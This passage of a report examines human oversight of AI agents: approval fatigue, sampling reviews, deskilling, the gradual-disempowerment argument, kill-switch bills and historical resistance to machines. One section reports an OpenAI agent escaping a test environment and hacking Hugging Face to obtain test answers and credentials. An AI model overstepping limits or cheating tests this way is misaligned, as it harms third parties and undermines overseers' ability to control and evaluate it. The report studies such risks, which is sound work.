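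Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested tasks closer to shopping and household paperwork. She had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. A second group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. A third group relied on an automated reviewer.

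The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than separate approval did, mostly because people avoided deciding in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them one at a time. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked around 60 percent of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to consider, all about everyday matters. More than a third of the actions were bad, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. A shopping agent that makes one bad purchase in 500 would give its user much less practice at rejecting actions.

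How a request is worded matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the files. A shopper who sees "Submit order 48213?" has the same problem, while "Pay $312 for size 9 shoes, no returns" would at least let them check the price, size and return terms.

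### When approval is worth having

Approval works better for a few large decisions than for many small ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. Many of the rejected plans were probably a matter of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people were reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource and contrasts a safeguard that requires approval five times a day with one that requires it five hundred times. The second appears to provide more oversight, but its user is likely to approve anything by the three-hundredth request. A shopper might do better to approve a weekly grocery budget and every purchase above $100 than to approve each grocery item.

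Attackers can exploit a tired reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would wear people down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Even without an attacker, warnings can fail when there are too many. Before Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order in 2022, the bank's system showed the trader a pop-up with 711 warning messages, which he could dismiss without scrolling through them.

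A reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the software. A bank clerk who sees only SCHUFA's score has no basis for disagreeing with it. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong almost half the time even when staff took part. A caseworker with a payslip would spot an income that Robodebt had averaged. So would the recipient, which is one reason to hear from the person before acting. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, where they could give evidence and question witnesses. Such hearings are a strong form of human review, but they take far longer than six minutes.

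Reviewers must be able to refuse approval without being penalized. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. By the same logic, an insurer should not judge its doctors by how many claims they deny or how fast they clear the queue. The paper also suggests rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment planted such errors, and a benefits agency could do the same every week.

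A small staff is better used checking a random sample of cases than glancing at every one. Checking 200 cases at six minutes each takes one person 20 hours, or two and a half working days. If 10 of the 200 are wrong, the error rate among all 8,000 is probably between 2 and 9 percent, and the agency knows it may be making hundreds of mistakes a day. In Michigan, where most of the fraud findings the computer made on its own were wrong, checking 20 of them would have exposed the problem.

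Checking a sample of cases doesn't help the families whose cases weren't in it unless the agency then fixes the system and reopens old decisions. The ICO therefore has a fair reason to say that spot checks are no substitute for a reviewer in each case. But an organization may protect people better if it admits its decisions are automated, samples them properly and uses the remaining staff time for complaints than if it reviews every case for 72 seconds to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

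A delay gives people a chance to catch what the reviewer missed. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reason to suspect fraud. An agent's unusually large transfer could wait in the same way while the agent's owner gets a message. For benefits, the delay should apply to taking money away, because holding up a family's grocery money for three days to check it would cause the harm the check is meant to prevent.

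Appeals direct a reviewer's time to cases where somebody who knows the facts has objected. They work badly when few people use them, as in private Medicare plans. An agency can make appeals easier by accepting them by phone and continuing to pay until it decides. The right to contest a decision, which EU and UK rules provide, is most useful to people who are well, literate and confident, so it can't replace checks that happen without anyone asking.

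### Someone to answer for it

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this evidence and still want a person to sign each decision. The Cigna case supports them because the review requirement, though it failed to produce careful reviews, helped reveal that they weren't happening. One patient grew suspicious of the medical director who had signed his refusal letter, and reporters used company records to count how many other claims she had refused. Patients could also sue Cigna for failing to carry out the proper review that state rules required. If the law had let software refuse the claims alone, the 1.2-second reviews would not have caused a scandal.

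The objection is that the blame may fall on the nearest human, who barely controls the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green adds that believing in human oversight makes officials falsely confident in adopting faulty algorithms, and reduces the pressure on the vendors and policymakers responsible for them.

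In the agency with 20 reviewers, each signs 400 decisions a day. At the error and catch rates assumed earlier, about seven of those are wrong. Firing a reviewer over one of them wouldn't help, because the replacement would have the same 72 seconds for each decision. The letters don't name the official who could have prevented many of the errors by hiring 100 reviewers instead of 20.

A law could correct this by making a senior official responsible for staffing and requiring the agency to publish the average time reviewers spend per case and the share of planted errors they catch. Green would go further and require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that their proposed oversight works. Few agencies could show that today, so his rule would block many systems that a signature requirement allows.

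## Could people lose control of an economy run by agents?

A reviewer with 72 seconds per case still has the authority to say no, but the software makes most of the decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the whole economy in a similar way, keeping their votes and property while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

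Kulveit and colleagues start from two ways people influence an economy. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and pay for labor about 60 percent. People may overlook how much this dependence protects them because they have never lived without it.

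Applied to economic decisions, the argument has five steps:

1. Firms that let AI decide on prices, purchases and investments become faster and cheaper than firms that keep people in charge, and take their customers.
2. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so fewer people can do the work or notice when AI does it badly.
3. As AI replaces paid work, people have less to spend and strikes lose their force, so companies gain less from serving them.
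4. Governments that collect most of their taxes from AI profits depend less on their citizens and respond less to what they want.
5. Each decision to delegate is voluntary and makes sense to whoever takes it, but together they make reversal ever more costly.

People might stay rich while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction. They support their case with history and economic theory but don't measure any of the steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Steps 3 and 4 depend on it most because they need AI that can do almost any job, whereas people's skills can fade with much simpler software.

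### Do firms that delegate win?

Suppose two online retailers each make 4 cents of profit on a dollar of sales. One hands its pricing and purchasing to agents, saves 3 cents, and passes 2 of them on to customers, so it now makes 5 cents. The other has to match the lower price or lose customers, and matching it cuts its profit to 2 cents. Its managers may prefer to keep people in charge, but its shareholders probably won't accept that for long.

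Customers save 2 cents on the dollar, so competition can make delegation good for them. Algorithmic trading had a similar benefit when it narrowed spreads on large companies' shares. But firms pass savings on only if they still compete. German gas stations' margins rose where they and all their local rivals seemed to use pricing software.

If a law required human approval at both retailers, neither could gain an advantage by dropping it. Step 1 is therefore a better argument for legal limits than for voluntary restraint by companies. Kulveit and colleagues support such limits but expect them to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

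Agents have had mixed results running whole businesses. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts and lost money. Newer models did better in a later round, but in 2026 Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, still ordered too many candles. None of these trials shows an agent-run company driving a human-run one out of business. The evidence for step 1 is better for narrow decisions, such as setting a price, than for running a whole business, though agents are improving quickly.

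People could also lose control because they can't tell when their agents are getting them worse deals, and so have no reason to step in. In the *Project Deal* trial (2026), Anthropic had agents haggle with one another over employees' belongings on the employees' behalf. Agents based on a stronger model got better prices, and the people with weaker agents generally didn't notice that they were doing worse.

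Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect trade between agents to become a new layer of the economy, too large and fast for people to oversee directly. They classify such markets by whether someone designed them and by how easily their effects reach the human economy. If agents trade test tokens on a closed exchange, its operator can reverse the losses, but Muse spends real money in stores, so its mistakes affect other people. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to unplanned markets whose effects easily reach the human economy, which could cause financial instability and greater inequality. They want people to design the markets in advance, for example with auctions that divide scarce resources fairly. Nobody has tried these proposals at scale.

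### Do people lose the skills to step back in?

Step 2 has the most direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancerous. Before the clinics had AI, doctors found such growths in 28 percent of patients. A few months after its introduction, they found them in 22 percent of the patients they examined without AI. The study wasn't randomized, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, but the doctors were experienced.

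People who are still learning may lose more. Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students a chatbot for math practice (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Their practice grades were 48 percent higher than those of classmates without it, but they scored 17 percent lower on an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

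The case closest to economic delegation is an accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm had long used software to account for fixed assets, such as machinery. When it stopped using the software, its accountants no longer understood the task well enough to do it and had to relearn it. The firm had not noticed the skill fading, which supports Kulveit and colleagues, but the loss wasn't permanent.

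Recovery time depends on how many experts remain. Suppose a benefits agency needs 100 caseworkers to manage without software. It delegates every decision, keeps its caseworkers to handle complaints, and loses a fifth of them each year without replacing them. After five years, 33 are left. If each can train two recruits in six months, the agency is back to about 100 within half a year. After ten years, 11 are left, and recovery takes two rounds of training, or a year. After twenty years, one is left, and recovery takes two and a half years. Once that person retires, the agency has to work out the job from old manuals. Waiting adds little to the recovery time at first, which makes it easy to keep putting off hiring new caseworkers.

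Step 2 also predicts that people will stop learning a skill because they expect AI to replace it, but none of these studies tests this. A skill lost this way would be harder to recover than one that has faded, because there would be no former experts to retrain.

### Would companies and governments stop listening?

Owners, judges and legislators are still human. An agent that runs a company works for its shareholders, and a legislature can tax the profits or restrict the agent. Societies have also delegated economic decisions before without permanently losing control of them. Berle and Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that shareholders in large American companies had lost control to professional managers. Congress passed new securities laws within two years, and shareholders kept receiving most of the profits.

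Kulveit and colleagues reply that such checks worked because companies and governments relied on human staff, such as clerks who could leak documents and soldiers who could refuse orders. They also doubt that owning assets is enough to keep power, and cite the English landowners who lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution. However, those landowners lost it to other people, and many stayed rich.

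Their main example for governments is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens, so it can ignore them more easily. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and still is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Pensioners are another counterexample. They can't strike and mostly pay little tax on wages, yet governments in rich democracies are careful not to upset them, because they vote.

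Norway and the pensioners show that political rights can survive without economic leverage, at least in countries where most other adults still work. No country has yet had an economy that didn't need most people's work, so steps 3 and 4 remain plausible but untested. Robodebt is a small-scale example of what might happen, because unemployed Australians had little leverage and got legal protection only after lawyers had taken the government to court.

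### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities. An agent left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, according to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages during the tests. The known damage was limited. The agent that broke in obtained several credentials and some internal datasets, and Hugging Face initially found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

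Experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that it had done what OpenAI asked, although it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word fit because hacking another company was clearly off limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

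The same could happen with an economic task. A company that tells an agent to get the lowest price from its suppliers may not think to add that the agent must not break into their computers. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. OpenAI has said that it added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, instead of judging each step alone. A manager who approves an agent's purchases one at a time could likewise miss a pattern that is obvious from the full list.

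However, the incident is weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, which would involve agents that work well enough that nobody wants to switch them off. OpenAI had not given the agents authority over anyone's money, and it had deliberately loosened their safeguards. Nobody depended on the agents, so stopping the test would not have interrupted anyone's wages or benefits. Fortunato uses the incident to argue that people will lose control by giving agents more tools and freedom each time they succeed. Delegation often grows this way, but the agents at OpenAI escaped from a test.

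### Two bills for emergencies

On July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order its developer to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The bill targets a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day (Knutsson (2026), in *AI kill switch bill could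 shut down rogue models*).

In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act (Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling the agents on an organization's network. Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent" (IANS (2026), in *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*), which overstates it, because the institute doesn't license anyone. Lawler presented the bill as an alternative to slowing down. "A pause is not a safeguard," he said, and argued that a moratorium on data centers doesn't provide a kill switch or a count of the agents already on a hospital's network.

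A shutdown order could stop a dangerous agent quickly, but it is a poor remedy for gradual dependence on agents. If one company's model decided most claims for food benefits, shutting it down would stop the payments, and officials would hesitate more as the number of affected families grew. Lawler's inventory might help more here, since an agency that knows where it uses agents can see what would stop working without them. Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse in January, along with Warner's, unless they pass before then.

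### The November dispute

AI companies disagree in public about how much people should hand over to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said his colleagues in the industry consider this inevitable, though not necessarily good, and urged his audience to reject the consensus (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He later published the lecture as an essay and stressed that the views were his own (Ball, *The Silent Consensus*, 2026).

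On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The article cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that he has often argued for human control and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

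Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, without naming Anthropic, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", also without naming the company, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it should do some tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where that would save lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting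 on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that other Anthropic leaders have endorsed a handover more explicitly.

All three companies sell or run agents, so they profit from delegation. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its own code in September. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task also leaves out the hardest economic cases, such as deciding a family's claim for food benefits, which is both an act of government and a routine task that software can do from start to finish.

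### Which delegations can people undo?

People have already reversed some delegations, which counts against step 5. Michigan gave up its fully automated fraud findings, and Australia ended Robodebt. In 2025 the payments company Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs with AI had lowered quality. In each case the system had performed badly, and people who could do the work were still available.

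Share trading shows how delegating work to machines can become practically irreversible when it succeeds. For much of 1968 the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays because brokers' clerks couldn't keep up with the paperwork for about 13 million shares a day. Americans now trade more than 10 billion shares a day. The markets could legally go back to clerks, but the clerks could process only a tiny fraction of the trades.

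| Delegation | What people need in order to take over again | What stopping can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | A few minutes to delete the card | Purchases that the store won't take back |
| Store pricing | Staff who know the costs and the competition | Past overcharging that nobody noticed |
| Benefit decisions | Trained caseworkers and readable records | Months that a family spent without money |
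| Approval of medical treatment | Clinicians, or a return to paying without approval | Pain and illness during the delay |
| Share trading | Far fewer trades | Losses from trades that stand |

Some warning signs are visible before an agency delegates decisions to AI. The change will be harder to reverse if the supplier owns the records, no other supplier could take over, or the government has already counted the savings in its budget. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount that AI spends without supervision. No government seems to publish either figure.

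A firm or agency can also switch the software off for a day to test whether it could take back a decision it has delegated. The aluminum producer Norsk Hydro had to do this without warning in 2019, when a cyberattack forced many of its plants to work by hand. Retired workers who remembered the old methods helped it keep much of its production going, but it still lost tens of millions of dollars.

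A cheaper precaution is to keep people in practice. The agency with 8,000 decisions a day could have caseworkers decide a random 2 percent, or 160 cases, from scratch. At six minutes each, these would take 16 hours, a day's work for two people. If twenty caseworkers took turns, each would practice one day in ten. The agency would pay for two extra staff to keep the option of reversing course. The twenty caseworkers couldn't replace the software overnight, but if each trained two recruits, the agency would have 60 within six months.

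## Did earlier resistance to machines protect workers?

The jobs argument for limiting AI agents is that they will take over paid work faster than people can find other work, so governments should slow their use. For example, a benefits agency that lets software decide claims no longer needs most of its caseworkers. People have made similar arguments about machines for centuries, so the jobs argument has a longer track record than most arguments about AI.

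### What AI has done to jobs so far

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US economy has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if their growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Its researchers found that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

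The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so the report isn't the work of AI's opponents.

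The best evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from payroll records up to September 2025. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so overhiring by a company during the pandemic wouldn't produce this pattern. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping a person do it.

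*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on the number of jobs. It did find slower real wage growth in occupations where people use AI most, especially among low-paid workers. Because it studied whole occupations, it could have missed a decline in jobs among the youngest workers. Even so, its wage finding differs from that of Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, who found that firms had adjusted mainly through hiring rather than pay.

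In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the US workforce is roughly five million people, though some respondents may have wrongly blamed AI. Job-loss figures also leave out people who were never hired. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 percent increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 percent reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). But that survey counted employers rather than jobs, so one large company's cuts could outweigh the new hires at many small ones.

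Researchers have linked AI fairly convincingly to weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Nobody has shown how much of the 1.5 million shortfall AI caused, and counts of job cuts due to AI rely on what employers say. None of these figures separates agents from chatbots and other AI. In *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey expects more jobs to be created than lost over the next decade, but estimates that about 11 million US workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

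### The Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire, knitters had used frames for two centuries and objected mainly to employers who used them to make shoddy stockings with cheaper, untrained labor. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who trimmed woolen cloth with heavy shears, feared that machines would end their trade. A 1551 law had banned one of these machines, the gig mill, but Parliament repealed it in 1809 after manufacturers lobbied for repeal.

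Some knitters won higher pay for a while by breaking knitting frames. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). The government made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, sent about 12,000 troops and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Yorkshire's croppers were right about what would happen to their own trade. In 1817 about a third of them had no work and even more had only part-time work, according to figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Other people got cheaper cloth, but most workers waited a long time for higher wages. Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

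Farm laborers were more successful at stopping a machine. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a rural laborer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830, laborers began burning barns, demanding higher wages and attacking threshing machines, often in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. They attacked 514 machines in the second half of that year alone. Caprettini and Voth (2020) counted more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties in *Rage against the Machines*.

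Caprettini and Voth found riots in 26.1 percent of the parishes where threshing machines had spread and in 13.6 percent of the others. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. To address this, they compared parishes by soil type, because early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, although they had been no more prone to unrest before. In parishes close to manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other work, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong.

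The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which were not carried out. Yet Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale for years. A 2017 version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas with riots. The laborers kept some winter work but remained poor. The riots also helped the campaign for the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote, but not farm laborers.

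### A man with a red flag

Britain's Locomotive Acts began as a compromise with the owners of steam vehicles. Critics feared the heavy engines would wreck roads and frighten horses. The 1861 act limited the vehicles' weight and speed, but also legally recognized them and ended discriminatory tolls. The number of steam vehicles then grew faster, according to *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982).

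The much stricter 1865 act set a speed limit of 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. According to the magazine Motor Sport, an 1878 act dropped the flag but still required someone to walk in front, so the common claim that the flag rule lasted until 1896 is untrue. The 1896 act freed vehicles under three tons from these rules.

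*Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015) repeats a claim that the 1865 act stopped innovation in powered road vehicles for 25 years. This is plausible for light steam carriages, but German inventors first built gasoline cars in the mid-1880s, so the law delayed those in Britain by about a decade. By 1913 Britain made more cars than Germany. The acts probably reduced accidents with horses, but nobody measured this.

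Horse-coach operators and railways lobbied for the restrictions, so the acts protected some businesses from competition. The acts probably saved few jobs, since demand for carters and grooms was growing anyway. Railway passengers and freight needed horses to get to and from the stations.

### The women at the switchboard

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced operators with dial phones and mechanical switches in more than half of its network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times to see what happened to the women. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately after the switch to dial.

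The operators won almost nothing. AT&T had replaced their independent unions with company unions in the early 1920s, and cities where operators had unionized were, if anything, somewhat more likely to switch to dial by 1940. US senators had more success in May 1930, when the Senate ordered dial phones removed from its side of the Capitol because senators resented doing an operator's work. The phone company then gave them phones that worked with or without dialing.

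AT&T took almost 60 years to convert its whole network to automatic switching, mostly for technical and financial reasons. The slow pace did not protect the women already working as operators. Ten years after a census recorded them in the job, women in cities that had converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that had not. Among women over 25, the share with any job was about 7 points lower than among similar women elsewhere. Those who found work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had jobs a year later, and many had been unemployed for a time or earned less than before.

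Young women who entered the labor market later were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became secretaries, often in industries that had not employed secretaries before, or worked in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell. In their research brief, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, they conclude that people in the 1920s and 1930s were wrong to fear that opportunities for the young had permanently disappeared. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when other employers weren't hiring.

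### The dockworkers' bargain

Unions have often asked for a share of the gains from machines instead of a ban on them. In *Unemployment in the United States*, the record of a congressional hearing, a labor witness, Mr. Green, testified that each new light-bulb machine had put 992 men out of work. He answered "Certainly not" when asked whether he would suppress such inventions.

Dockworkers have bargained over machines more successfully than any other group in this section. In 1960, as shipping containers began to replace loose cargo, the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers bring in machines. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed that registered dockworkers would not lose their jobs to the machines. East Coast dockworkers later won a guaranteed annual income. Marc Levinson reports in *The Box* (2006) that hiring on Manhattan's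 piers fell by about 90 percent between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, partly because ships moved to New Jersey. Many of the existing workers therefore had an income while their trade shrank, but their sons had far fewer jobs. Consumers gained from cheaper shipping.

East and Gulf Coast dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. Their contract, which members ratified in February 2025, raises pay by 62 percent over six years and lasts until September 2030. It bars fully automated equipment and allows partly automated cranes only with job guarantees. Dockworkers have unusual power because a few tens of thousands can stop much of the country's trade.

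The cost of the ban on full automation is unclear. McKinsey found in 2018 that automated ports had lower operating costs than conventional ones but were also less productive at handling cargo. At the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, a study commissioned by the employers found that paid hours had risen faster than at other terminals, while one commissioned by the union found that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year.

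### Taxis and trucks without drivers

Opponents of driverless vehicles worry about safety and jobs. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, and the Teamsters union has campaigned for laws requiring a person in each cab. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's regulators could already deal with the risks. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. In 2024, Kentucky's legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill allowing driverless vehicles, but the bill required a driver in the heaviest trucks until July 31, 2026.

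Regulators have stopped individual companies more effectively. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later. Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding, although rioters burned several of its cars in Los Angeles in 2025.

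The safety argument now favors Waymo's cars. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles without a driver, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so this distance was too short to measure deaths reliably. The cars also make unusual mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses.

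The record for trucks is much shorter. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks at the truck manufacturer's request. There is little evidence that driverless vehicles have reduced the number of driving jobs nationally, so nobody can yet say whether the Teamsters' fears were right.

| Case | What opponents feared | Limit they won, and how long it lasted | What happened to workers | What happened to everyone else |
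|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Lower pay and the end of skilled trades | Higher pay for some knitters, for a short time | Croppers lost their trade | Cheaper cloth, but slow wage growth until about 1840 |
| Swing riots | No winter work | Fewer threshing machines, for years | Kept some winter work but stayed poor | Slower adoption of new technology nearby |
| Locomotive Acts | Damaged roads and frightened horses | Low speed limits and a person walking ahead, 1865 to 1896 | Little effect | A late start for British cars |
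| Telephone operators | Lost jobs | Almost none | Older operators lost work and pay, later generations did not | A network that could keep growing |
| Dockworkers | Lost jobs | Income guarantees from the 1960s, and a ban on full automation until 2030 | Existing workers did well, but there were fewer new jobs | Cheaper shipping |
| Driverless vehicles | Crashes and lost jobs | Suspensions and some temporary rules, while governors vetoed several bills | Too early to tell | Fewer serious crashes where Waymo operates |

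### Did resistance fail, or did it decide who gained?

Many economic historians see resistance to machines mainly as an obstacle to growth. Joel Mokyr argued in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that people who stand to lose from a technology often use politics to block it, and that societies stagnate when these efforts succeed. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma found similar opposition to inventions including margarine and refrigeration. He thought opposition was strongest when people expected the losses soon and the benefits much later.

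In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey argues that industrialization began in Britain partly because workers there had lost the power to stop it. Earlier rulers, he says, often sided with craftsmen against machines because they feared unrest. By the late eighteenth century, manufacturers and merchants had more influence in Britain than craft guilds did, and the government used troops to protect their machines. Frey also thinks that many of the workers were right to resist, because they and often their children never shared in the gains.

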